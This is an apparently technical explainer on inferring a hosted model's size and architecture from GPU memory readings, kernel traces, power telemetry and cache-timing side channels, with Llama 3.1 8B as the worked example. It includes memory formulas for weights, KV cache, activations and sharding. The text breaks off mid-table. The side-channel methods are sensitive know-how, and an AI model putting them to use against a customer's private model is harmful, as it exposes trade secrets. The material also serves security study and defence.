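# Inferring a model's size and architecture from GPU memory use and kernel traces

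## What can be measured when a GPU runs a neural network?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such calculations, so companies train and run large ones on GPUs or similar chips, which many companies rent instead of buying. The operator is the company that runs the data center and rents out the GPUs, and the customer is the person or company that rents them to run a model.

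Customers often treat their models as trade secrets, but a running model occupies memory, keeps the chip busy in a regular pattern and draws electricity. Anyone who can measure these effects can infer some of the model's properties. Security researchers have used such measurements to recover the types, sizes and number of a network's layers without reading the network itself.

### The network and its dimensions

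A neural network's parameters, also called weights, are the values it learns in training, and the model's size is how many it has. The network computes in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's output with its own parameters. The types, order, number and dimensions of the layers make up the architecture.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the hidden dimension. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025), a study of how the structure of open language models relates to their performance, treats the hidden dimension as a model's width and the number of layers as its depth.

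Each transformer layer has two main blocks. The attention block mixes information between tokens, dividing that work among several attention heads. The feed-forward block handles each token separately, expanding its vector to a greater length, called the feed-forward width, and then shrinking it back. The *llama3* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists the network's parts in order: token embeddings (a table with one vector per token), the stack of layers, a normalization that rescales the result, and a final projection that turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

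Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient running example. Meta released it on July 23, 2024 and published its dimensions, so anyone can check a guess against them.

| Dimension | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Hidden dimension | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward width | 14,336 |
| Attention heads | 32 |
| Key-value heads | 8 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |
| Parameters | about 8.03 billion |

Meta's documents confirm most of this. The model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists only the model's rounded size and its use of grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. The first five rows of the table match Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper explains that using 8 key-value heads speeds up inference and shrinks the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

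Sources differ slightly on the vocabulary size. Meta's paper gives 128,000 tokens, of which 100,000 come from an existing tokenizer and 28,000 were added for languages other than English. The code in PyTorch's *model builders* gives 128,256 for the earlier Llama 3 8B, as does a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for a third party's model named after Llama 3.1 8B. According to a reply in HV-Khurdula's forum thread *tokenizer.vocab_size is 128000, however len(tokenizer) is 128256*, the other 256 are special tokens, which mark such things as the beginning of a text. The thread concerns a later Llama model, but the numbers are the same. The larger number, 128,256, determines the size of the matrices.

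The more exact parameter count comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose page *Llama-3.1-8b-instruct* (2024) puts the instruction-tuned version at 8.03 billion. The dimensions lead to the same number:

- Attention, per layer: two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024 (8 key-value heads of length 128), or 41.9 million parameters.
- Feed-forward, per layer: three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, or 176.2 million.
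- All 32 layers, with their small normalization vectors: 6.98 billion.
- Embedding table and final projection: 128,256 × 4,096 each, or 1.05 billion together.

The exact sum is 8,030,261,248 parameters. A vocabulary of 128,000 would give 8.028 billion, which also rounds to 8.03 billion, so NVIDIA's figure can't be used to settle the dispute over the 256 tokens. It is precise enough to show that Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices for the embedding table and the final projection. Some models use a single matrix for both, which would reduce the total here to only 7.50 billion. An observer who starts from a total may therefore be able to infer some details of the architecture but not others.

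### Inference and training

In machine learning, inference means using a finished model, which is unrelated to an observer inferring things about it. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data enter at the first layer and leave at the last, and the parameters don't change. The batch size is the number of inputs processed together in one pass. A larger batch uses the chip more efficiently because the GPU can read a weight from memory once and apply it to many inputs.

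Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer step after the forward pass. The program compares the output with the right answer. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. The optimizer uses these gradients to update the parameters, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

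Training takes more memory than inference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists four things that must fit in each GPU's memory during training: parameters, gradients, optimizer states (extra numbers the optimizer keeps for each parameter) and activations (the intermediate results of the layers). For its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta spread these over up to 16,384 GPUs. With this kind of splitting, called sharding, a reading from one GPU may describe only a small piece of a model.

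### One forward pass on the GPU

A program for an NVIDIA GPU starts on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how code on the CPU copies data into the GPU's memory, starts code running on the GPU, and can wait for that code to finish. Data-center GPUs have their own memory, separate from the CPU's. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB, and loading Llama 3.1 8B fills about 16 GB of it at the usual two bytes per parameter. The first signal is therefore the amount of GPU memory the program holds, which jumps when the weights are loaded and stays high until the program frees them.

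A function that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, and starting one is called a launch. Each launch runs many threads, which apply the same code to different pieces of the data. Programmers group threads into blocks, which hold at most 1,024 threads each on current GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*. Multiplying by a large matrix usually takes many blocks, and the number of blocks depends on the dimensions of the matrices. An observer who can see the size of a launch therefore has a clue to the width of a layer.

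In Llama 3.1 8B, the first kernels look up the vectors of the input tokens in the embedding table. The next kernels compute the first layer, which consists of a normalization, the multiplications that produce queries, keys and values, the attention calculation, another multiplication, a second normalization, and the feed-forward multiplications. Software often fuses several of these steps into one kernel or splits one step among several kernels, so the number of launches per layer varies from program to program. The repetition across layers is more dependable, because all 32 layers have the same shape and much the same sequence of kernels runs 32 times before the final projection. Kernel order thus depends on depth and layer type, and kernel duration depends on the dimensions of the matrices, since a larger multiplication takes longer on the same chip.

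Kernel launches are asynchronous, so the CPU code continues without waiting for the kernel to finish, or even start. A CPU log of launch times therefore shows only when the CPU submitted the work. To measure how long a kernel ran, an observer needs a clock on the GPU or a point at which the CPU waits for the kernel to finish.

Kernels also read and write memory. Each multiplication reads its weights and the previous step's results, then writes new results, so memory traffic grows with the sizes of the matrices. The data pass through caches, which are small, fast memories close to the computing units. The H100's second-level cache holds 50 MB. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 218 million parameters, far too many to fit, so each layer's weights replace the previous layer's in the cache, along with any data another program had stored there. That program's next reads are then slower than usual,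 and whoever runs it can tell from the delay that a large amount of data has just passed through the cache.

Power draw is the least detailed of these signals. A GPU draws more power when it multiplies matrices than when it is idle, up to a rated limit of 700 watts for the H100s in Meta's training cluster. A record of power over time shows when the chip was working and roughly how hard. When a language model generates text, it normally repeats the forward pass for each new token, so the pattern of kernels, traffic and power repeats many times a second, while the KV cache slowly increases memory use.

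### Telemetry, profilers and side channels

Telemetry consists of the memory, power and utilization readings that an operator collects to run and bill a fleet of machines. It is easy to collect but coarse. A kernel often finishes in microseconds, so a power reading taken once a second averages over thousands of kernels, and later analysis cannot recover their order.

A profiler records individual kernels or reads hardware counters, which tally events such as cache misses. Its output can be a kernel trace, which lists the kernels in time order with their durations and sometimes their names, launch sizes and memory traffic. Developers use profilers to find out why their own programs are slow, and they usually accept that collecting this detail slows the programs further. Most of the disagreement about what an operator can learn comes from the difference between a kernel trace and a telemetry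 log. An experiment that recovers every layer of a network from a kernel trace is no evidence that the layers could be recovered from a billing database.

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation that discloses something it was not meant to disclose. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) stresses that attackers who use side channels need no flaw in the software, because they observe how the hardware behaves. The survey sorts the leaks by source: caches, memory access, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions, and the moments when a shared GPU switches from one program to another. Telemetry and profiler output can both serve as side channels, since the term describes how someone uses a measurement. The operator's memory reading is plain telemetry when used for billing, but becomes a side channel when someone uses it to infer the size of the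 customer's model.

### Co-tenants and operators

A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same machine or GPU. The system doesn't let a co-tenant see its neighbor's job, so the co-tenant can only run its own program and notice when it slows down. This is why so much of the research on shared machines concerns caches and timing. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that such attacks can work without breaching the isolation between customers.

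How much a co-tenant can measure depends on how the GPU is shared. Wang and Oswald (2024) compare NVIDIA's methods in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. Multi-Process Service runs several programs at once but does not fully separate their memory addresses, so they consider it unsuitable for customers who do not trust one another. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs separate the address spaces. Multi-Instance GPU also gives each instance its own computing cores, memory and cache, so co-tenants compete for far fewer resources. Exploiting the resources that are still shared requires detailed knowledge of the chip, which researchers have often had to reverse-engineer because NVIDIA publishes few details.

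The operator has more access than an outsider because its own software runs underneath the customer's. Wang and Oswald describe the attacker that Intel designed SGX to defend against, SGX being a technology for protecting a program on a machine whose owner the user does not trust. That attacker controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones), and decides when programs run and how memory is laid out. A company that rents out virtual machines normally has much of this control, though how much depends on the kind of service it sells. It also owns the building and already has meters there, so it can measure power draw without having to get a probe near the chip, as an outsider would.

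With that much control, an operator could in principle copy the GPU's memory, including the model's weights, unless hardware encryption prevented it. It is harder to judge how much the operator could learn without accessing the model's weights or code. Experiments with co-tenants help a little, because an operator could probably recover whatever a co-tenant can recover by competing for a cache, if only by running a co-tenant of its own. But it would have to do this deliberately, and its existing logs may not contain such information.

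### What an observer may want to infer

The targets are the model family (such as a Llama-style transformer or a convolutional network for images), the parameter count, the depth, the hidden dimension, the batch size, and whether the job is training or inference. Weights are much harder to infer. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast neural networks with cryptographic keys, the classic target of side-channel attacks, because a key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network may have billions of parameters. An architecture is closer in size to a key, since six whole numbers (the first six rows of the table above) describe most of what distinguishes Llama 3.1 8B from other models of its family. A signal too coarse to reveal the weights could still be enough to infer those six numbers.

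It may not even have to disclose all six, because an observer who recognizes a released model can look up the rest. *From Parameters to Performance*, for example, provides a dataset listing the layers, hidden dimension, heads and vocabulary of many open models. An observer can't look up a new architecture this way, so a customer who has designed one is better protected than a customer who has downloaded a popular model, though the second customer also has less to hide.

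These signals are noisy. Mohammadi and colleagues list varying input sizes, mixed numerical precision, compiler optimizations and hardware scheduling as factors that alter them even when the architecture stays the same. Batch size and the switch from inference to training also alter them, and both can change from one hour to the next on the same model. A bigger batch takes up more memory and often makes kernels run longer, much as a bigger model would, so an observer estimating the model's size has to separate the two effects.

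## How does a model's size determine the GPU memory it needs?

A job's memory footprint is the amount of GPU memory it holds, as measured from outside the job. Anyone who knows the model and the software settings can calculate most of the footprint in advance. The weights take a fixed number of bytes per parameter. The rest depends on how much text the job processes at once and whether the job is training or inference.

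### Inference

During inference, the GPU holds the weights, the KV cache and some working space:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + working space

A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, an 8-bit number takes 1, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. The 8.03 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B take 16.1 GB at 16 bits, 8.0 GB at 8 bits and 4.0 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, saves slightly less than this in practice, because most low-precision formats add scale factors and many developers leave some layers at 16 bits. A tool that counts in units of 2³⁰ bytes, rather than 10⁹, would show the 16.06 billion bytes of 16-bit weights as 14.96, about 7% less.

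For the KV cache, every layer stores one key and one value per token for each key-value head:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The head size is the length of each key or value, 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. At 16 bits the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, so a text of 8,192 tokens needs 1.07 GB. The model accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens, according to the configurations in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which tests language models on differential equations. One text of that length, or sixteen texts of 8,192 tokens, would need 17.2 GB, more than the weights do.

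The KV cache formula includes neither the hidden dimension nor the feed-forward width, so the cache grows much more slowly than the parameter count across the Llama 3 models. The table below applies the two formulas to the dimensions in that paper and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | KV cache per token at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2.5 GB | 32,768 bytes |
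| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 6.4 GB | 114,688 bytes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.03 billion | 16.1 GB | 131,072 bytes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 141 GB | 327,680 bytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405.9 billion | 812 GB | 516,096 bytes |

The 8B model has two and a half times as many parameters as the 3B model, but its cache is only 14% larger per token. The 405B model has fifty times as many parameters as the 8B model and about four times the cache per token.

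Working space holds intermediate results that the GPU needs only briefly. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a prompt of 8,192 tokens in one pass, each expanded feed-forward result takes 235 MB, and the next layer can reuse the space. The final scores can take more because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, as *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) points out. Scores for all 8,192 tokens would take 2.1 GB at 16 bits. Generating text requires scores only for the last token, so it can avoid most of this memory use, but training requires them for every token.

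The GPU's driver and libraries add a roughly constant amount, typically hundreds of megabytes. Some inference servers reserve most of the remaining memory for the KV cache when they start, so their memory use is much larger than the sum above.

### Weights, gradients and optimizer state in training

Most large training jobs use mixed precision, which means that they do most calculations in 16 bits and apply the updates in 32 bits. The most common optimizers are Adam and its variants. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the squared gradient (the variance). Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the bytes per parameter for this combination:

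- 16-bit weight: 2 bytes
- 16-bit gradient: 2 bytes
- 32-bit copy of the weight: 4 bytes
- Momentum: 4 bytes
- Variance: 4 bytes

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, and the last three items, which are optimizer state, account for 12 of them. Training keeps the 32-bit copy because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Llama 3.1 8B therefore needs 128.5 GB for training, not counting activations. That is eight times what its weights need for inference, and more than the 80 GB on an H100.

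The figure of 16 bytes is only a convention, and other recipes give other totals.

| Recipe | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total per parameter | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision, Adam | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 bytes | 128.5 GB |
| Same, with 32-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 bytes | 144.5 GB |
| Same as the first row, with 16-bit momentum and variance | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 bytes | 96.4 GB |
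| Mixed precision, plain gradient descent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 bytes | 64.2 GB |
| 32 bits throughout, Adam | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 bytes | 128.5 GB |

Mixed precision saves no memory here compared with training entirely in 32 bits, although it shrinks the activations. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes momentum and variance as typically 16-bit, which would give 8 bytes of optimizer state per parameter, but its formula uses 12. A published multiplier may therefore not match what a program stores.

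Fine-tuning can change the total even more. If a customer freezes most of the weights, the program needs gradients and optimizer state only for the rest, so the total can be little more than 2 bytes per parameter. Some programs also reduce GPU memory use by moving optimizer state to the CPU's memory.

Rajbhandari and colleagues also describe two less predictable sources of memory overhead. The first is the temporary buffer in which training libraries often gather all the gradients before GPUs exchange them. A 32-bit buffer takes 6 GB for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *ZeRO* caps it at a constant size. The second is fragmentation, where free memory is split into pieces too small for the next request. In extreme cases, jobs ran out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

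### Activations

The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results of the forward pass, so a training program has to store them or compute them again. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive a formula for how much one transformer layer stores:

activation memory per layer, in bytes = sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each text, b is the batch size on one GPU, h is the hidden dimension and a is the number of attention heads. The formula assumes 16-bit activations and dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero and has to remember which ones. The terms come from these parts of the layer:

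- The attention block stores 11sbh bytes for its inputs, queries, keys, values and one dropout mask.
- It also stores 5as²b bytes for the attention scores, which relate every token to every other token in each head, and for results derived from them.
- The feed-forward block stores 19sbh bytes, mostly for the expanded vectors.
- The two normalizations store 4sbh bytes for their inputs.

Activation memory is proportional to the batch size. It grows faster than the text length s, because the memory for attention scores grows with the square of s. In large models, these scores can take up more memory than all the layer's other activations. For GPT-3 with texts of 2,048 tokens, the attention term 5as/h equals 80, while the term for the other activations is 34.

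Recomputation saves memory by discarding activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation keeps only each layer's input, 2sbh bytes, but Korthikanti and colleagues found that it lengthened their training runs by 30–40%. They propose recomputing only the attention scores and the results derived from them, which use a lot of memory but take little computation. For GPT-3 this removes 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the computation.

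Fused attention has much the same effect. Kernels such as FlashAttention calculate the scores in small blocks, use each block immediately and never write the full set to the GPU's main memory. The backward pass recalculates the blocks. This nearly eliminates the quadratic term, leaving about 34sbh bytes per layer.

The next table applies the three formulas to the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for a single text.

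| What the program stores | Bytes per layer | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | sbh × (34 + 5as/h) | 30.6 GB | 380 GB |
| All except attention scores | 34sbh | 9.1 GB | 36.5 GB |
| Only the input of each layer | 2sbh | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB |

These numbers are approximate because Korthikanti and colleagues assume an older design than Llama's. Their layer has dropout and two feed-forward matrices, whereas Llama's has no dropout, three feed-forward matrices and fewer key-value heads. Even so, changing the settings can alter activation memory more than a hundredfold for the same architecture.

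Published formulas for activation memory also disagree. Rajbhandari and colleagues use a rougher one for models like GPT-2, equivalent to 24sbh bytes per layer, with no separate term for attention scores. It gives about 60 GB for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on batches of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each. Recomputation reduces this to about 8 GB. By comparison, the model's weights take 3 GB and its full training state takes 24 GB.

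### Sharding

In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, so adding GPUs does not reduce the memory each one needs for the model. If 64 GPUs trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, each would need 128.5 GB, plus memory for activations.

Sharding removes the duplicates by giving each GPU only part of the data. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to shard the optimizer state, then optionally the gradients, and then also the weights. When a GPU needs weights that it doesn't hold, the other GPUs send them, and it discards them after use. For P parameters on N GPUs, the mixed-precision recipe gives these shares:

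| What the GPUs shard | Bytes on each GPU | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 GPUs | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 128.5 GB | 128.5 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4P + 12P/N | 44.2 GB | 33.6 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2P + 14P/N | 30.1 GB | 17.8 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16P/N | 16.1 GB | 2.0 GB |

With everything sharded over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 16.1 GB, the same as the weights take for inference on one GPU. Activations need additional memory, which this kind of sharding does not reduce because it depends on the part of the batch that each GPU processes.

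Other methods split the computation itself. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among GPUs, but each GPU still keeps its own copy of some activations. Splitting a layer over eight GPUs therefore reduces the 34 in Korthikanti and colleagues' formula to 13, rather than to 4.25, an eighth of its value. They remove the remaining duplicates with sequence parallelism, which also divides those activations along the text.

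Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages and gives each stage to a different GPU or group of GPUs. Memory use is uneven because the first stage must start several small batches before the last stage finishes one. With a common schedule, the first stage stores as many activations as the whole network would for one small batch, however few layers it holds. Meta's engineers met this imbalance when training Llama 3.1 405B, and removed one layer each from the first and last stages to balance the load.

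For most of that training, Meta combined 8-way tensor parallelism with 16-way pipeline parallelism, so 128 GPUs together held one copy of the model. Each GPU held an average of 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.3 GB of 16-bit weights, less than half of what Llama 3.1 8B needs on a single GPU. For very long texts, Meta also divided each one among 16 GPUs.

Inference also requires sharding when a model is too large for one GPU. At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 812 GB, which exceeds the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s, so a customer needs a second server or quantization. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits reduces them to 406 GB, which fits on one server.

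### How accurately can tools predict memory?

Companies that share GPUs among many jobs want to know whether a training job will run out of memory before they start it. Researchers have therefore built tools that predict a job's peak memory from its code or architecture. The errors of these tools measure how tightly a known model and known settings determine memory use.

PyTorch's memory manager requests memory in large segments and keeps freed space for later use. A tool outside the job counts the whole segments, so adding up the sizes of all stored data does not give the memory use it reports. The total also depends on the order of events. In an example from *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025), the same data need 196 MB or 118 MB, depending on when the program frees one block. Moving the instruction that clears old gradients can also change memory use.

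An earlier tool, VeritasEst, deals with this by running part of the training job on a CPU and recording when the program allocates and frees memory. It then adjusts the timing to resemble a GPU's and replays the events in a simulation of PyTorch's memory manager. In *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis*, Shi and Elkhatib (2025) tested it on 16 convolutional networks for images, with five optimizers and many batch sizes. The median error was 5.46%, but errors with plain gradient descent ranged from 0.17% to 32.56%. They also reran jobs with memory limited to the predicted amount. The failure rate was 13.59%, counting both wrong predictions about running out of memory and jobs that failed under this limit. The tests included no language models and no training across several GPUs.

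xMem uses the same approach with a more detailed simulation, and its tests include transformers. Over 5,209 runs with 22 smaller models, the median error was about 3% for convolutional networks and 4% for transformers. Shi and colleagues then tried three larger language models on an A100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU:

| Model | Median error of xMem | Median error of DNNMem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 1.0% | 37% |
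| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 44.6% |

DNNMem is an older tool that calculates memory from the network's structure without running the code. Shi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description, so the original might be more accurate. The comparison still suggests that most of xMem's accuracy comes from observing the customer's program. The test on larger models was also easy because it used a batch size of 1 and only two optimizers, both of which need little memory.

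A prediction that is only 3% too low can still crash a job by leaving it too little memory. xMem's median error was below 10% for all 22 smaller models, but its failure rate was below 20% for only 15 of them. xMem also covers only single-GPU training.

Tools that do not run the code are less accurate. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, compared three of them:

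- Horus is a formula based on the model's structure. It overestimated the memory of simple feed-forward networks throughout, and could err in either direction on real models.
- FakeTensor is a PyTorch feature that works out the size of each result without calculating it. Over 2,030 training runs with image models, its median error was 1.16 GB, and 1% of runs had errors above 6.8 GB. It consistently underestimated, and it gave no estimate at all for many transformers.
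- GPUMemNet is the authors' own tool, a neural network trained on measurements of artificial models. It chose the correct 8 GB range for 86–88% of transformers and 81–83% of convolutional networks.

GPUMemNet made its largest error on GPT-2, which contains a type of layer missing from its training data. An 8 GB range is also wide, at a fifth of the test GPUs' 40 GB. According to the study, the same training job can need different amounts of memory on different GPU models, so a correct prediction for one may not hold for another.

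The tool was less accurate at predicting utilization from the same information. It sorted jobs into low, medium and high on three measures of how busy the GPU was. For transformers, accuracy was 82% on how often the computing units were active and only 62% on memory activity. For simple feed-forward networks, accuracy on one measure was 94% even though the tool missed every job in the high class, because few jobs were in that class. The inputs were mostly totals, such as parameter counts and numbers of layers of each type, so a more detailed description of the network might predict utilization better.

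## Can a memory reading be turned back into a parameter count?

The prediction tools calculate memory use from a known program. An observer outside the job has only the total and has to work backwards to the model. Many models fit the same reading, because the total depends on the parameter count, the precision and the size of the KV cache.

### Different models with the same footprint

Numerical precision alone can change the estimate eightfold. 16 GB of weights could be 4 billion parameters at 32 bits each, 8 billion at 16 bits, 16 billion at 8 bits or 32 billion at 4 bits. If every 128 four-bit weights share one 16-bit scale factor, each weight takes 4.125 bits on average, and 16 GB holds 31 billion parameters instead of 32 billion.

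During training, the bytes per parameter also depend on the setup. If weights, gradients and optimizer state take 60 GB, the model could have 3.75 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, 5 billion at 12 bytes or 7.5 billion at 8 bytes. If the customer has frozen most of the weights, the model could have nearly 30 billion parameters.

An observer can also mistake KV cache for weights. Ignoring working space, a job that holds 24 GB, with both weights and cache at 16 bits, could be Llama 3.1 8B with 61,000 tokens in its cache or Llama 3.2 3B with 153,000. Customers can set the precision of the cache separately from that of the weights. vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, offers cache formats from 16 bits down to 3 bits per number, so the same amount of cache memory can hold about five times as many tokens at 3 bits as at 16.

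During training, a small model with a large batch can use as much memory as a larger model with a small batch. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.2 1B needs about 20 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and Llama 3.2 3B needs about 51 GB. Each text of 2,048 tokens adds 2.3 GB of activations to the smaller model and 6.0 GB to the larger one, by the approximate formula of 34sbh bytes per layer. The 1B model with a batch of 16 texts takes 56 GB, and the 3B model with a single text takes 57 GB. An observer who guessed the wrong batch size could misestimate the parameter count by a factor of 2.6.

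When a job runs on several GPUs, the observer also needs to know whether each GPU holds a full copy of the model or only part of one. The documentation of SGLang, another serving engine, includes a command that runs Llama 3 8B on four GPUs as two copies, each split over two GPUs. At 16 bits, each GPU then holds about 8 GB of weights. The same readings would fit one model with 16 billion parameters split over all four GPUs, or four copies of a model with 4 billion parameters.

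Some jobs copy part of a model and split the rest across GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When vLLM runs several copies of such a model, it can divide the experts among all the GPUs while each copy keeps its own attention layers. Adding up the readings from all the GPUs would count the attention layers several times, while a reading from one GPU would leave out most of the experts.

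One GPU may also hold two models. vLLM lets a customer run two instances on the same GPU and give each half of the memory. An observer who saw only the GPU's total memory use could mistake them for one model.

### Reserved, allocated and reported memory

These calculations assume that the reading measures memory in use, but often it doesn't. Most machine-learning software requests memory from the GPU's driver in large pieces and manages it internally, which makes it necessary to distinguish three quantities:

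- Allocated memory holds the program's tensors, which are the arrays that store its weights, activations and other data.
- Reserved memory is everything the software has obtained for tensors, including the part that is currently empty.
- Reported memory is the figure from an outside tool such as nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitor. It includes the reserved memory and whatever the driver and other libraries have taken for themselves.

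Memory that a program has freed but PyTorch has kept still appears as used in nvidia-smi, according to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*. PyTorch keeps this memory because returning it to the driver would make the CPU wait for the GPU, as zdevito (2022) explains in *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator*. The reported figure therefore usually reflects the highest use so far. If a program once needed 60 GB, PyTorch keeps 60 GB until the customer's code tells it to release the unused part or a new request would otherwise fail.

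PyTorch has functions that report allocated and reserved memory separately, but they run inside the customer's program, so an operator who sees only the reported figure cannot tell how much of that memory is unused.

Rounding matters much less, and is negligible for a model that takes several gigabytes. According to zdevito, PyTorch's allocator obtains 2 MB at a time for tensors under 1 MB, 20 MB for tensors between 1 and 10 MB, and multiples of 2 MB for larger ones. Fragmentation can waste more memory than rounding, especially when the batch size changes often.

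Other software reserves a share of the GPU's memory regardless of the model. By default, JAX, a machine-learning library from Google, takes 75% when it runs its first operation, according to JAX's *GPU memory allocation*. An observer can't assume that figure, since NVIDIA typically sets the share to 80% or 90%, according to its *Tips for High-Performance LLMs with JAX and XLA*. TensorFlow, an older library from Google, takes nearly all the memory of every GPU visible to the program, according to TensorFlow's guide. A program that calculates on only one of eight visible GPUs may therefore appear to fill the memory of all eight.

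vLLM's default has changed over time. An older configuration page gives the engine's share of GPU memory as 90%, and the stable documentation gives it as 92%. In the newest documentation, NVIDIA and AMD GPUs use a different method by default. The engine first reserves a range of addresses for the KV cache without using physical memory. After its warm-up runs, it measures how much memory is still free and by default fills all of it with cache. Where this method is not available, the share is still 92%.

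| Software | Default | Approximate reading on an 80 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, older version | 90% | 72 GB |
| vLLM, stable version | 92% | 74 GB |
| vLLM, newest documentation | All memory free after warm-up | Close to 80 GB |
| JAX | 75% | 60 GB |
| TensorFlow | Nearly all | Close to 80 GB |
| PyTorch | As needed, with freed memory kept | Highest use so far |

Actual readings can differ from these defaults. In the GitHub thread *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, one commenter explains that vLLM reserves as much memory as possible for the cache. Another user, running a mixture-of-experts model over eight GPUs, saw only 50 GB of 80 GB in use on nvidia-smi. Customers can also give vLLM an exact cache size in bytes. The total then depends on the model's size again, but an observer would need to know the cache size to infer the model's size from it.

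### A serving GPU that holds 72 GB

Suppose an operator knows that a customer's job is a serving engine and sees that it holds 72 GB on a single 80 GB GPU. The weights can't take more than 72 GB, so the GPU holds at most 36 billion parameters at 16 bits or 144 billion at 4 bits. But 72 GB is 90% of the GPU's memory, a share that serving engines commonly reserve. With that setting, a model with 1 billion parameters would produce the same reading as one with 30 billion, so the reading reflects the engine's settings more than the model's size.

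Memory readings from the start of the job are more informative. According to vLLM's documentation for Intel's Gaudi accelerators, the engine loads the weights, runs a forward pass on dummy data to estimate memory use, and then allocates the KV cache. If the job's memory rises by 16 GB, stays there for a while and then jumps to 72 GB, the first rise is probably the weights.

| Precision of the weights | Most parameters that fit in 72 GB | Parameters in a 16 GB rise |
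|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 18 billion | 4 billion |
| 16 bits | 36 billion | 8 billion |
| 8 bits | 72 billion | 16 billion |
| 4 bits | 144 billion | 32 billion |

Few customers serve language models at 32 bits, so the model probably has 8, 16 or 32 billion parameters. An observer can't tell which from the memory readings. Llama 3.1 8B takes 16.1 GB at 16 bits, so the customer may be running it, but a private model or a quantized larger one could take the same amount. A kernel trace could help, because the matrix dimensions don't depend on how many bits each weight takes.

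This method also requires the engine to load the weights before it reserves memory. JAX usually reserves memory first, so the reading jumps straight to 60 GB and the weights then fill memory that already counts as used. Even with vLLM, an operator who records memory use too rarely could miss the step.

The upper limits in the table are more reliable than the estimates from the rise, but they apply only to weights in this GPU's memory. If the GPU is one of eight that share a model, it may hold only an eighth of the parameters. Some weights may also be in the CPU's memory, since vLLM can keep part of a model there and copy it to the GPU during each forward pass. Its documentation gives the example of a 24 GB GPU that runs a 13-billion-parameter model at 16 bits by using 10 GB of CPU memory. Dividing 24 GB by 2 bytes would give a limit of 12 billion parameters, which is too low. Such a job would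 at least produce heavy traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The limit also depends on the lowest precision the observer considers possible, and would double to 288 billion if the customer used 2-bit weights.

### Sixty-four training GPUs that hold 60 GB each

For training, suppose that 64 GPUs each hold 60 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state, and that the observer knows the recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter. If every GPU has a complete copy, the model has 60 / 16 = 3.75 billion parameters. If the GPUs shard everything, they hold 3,840 GB of distinct data between them, and the model has 240 billion parameters. Partial sharding gives answers in between:

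| Arrangement | Bytes on each GPU for P parameters | Parameters |
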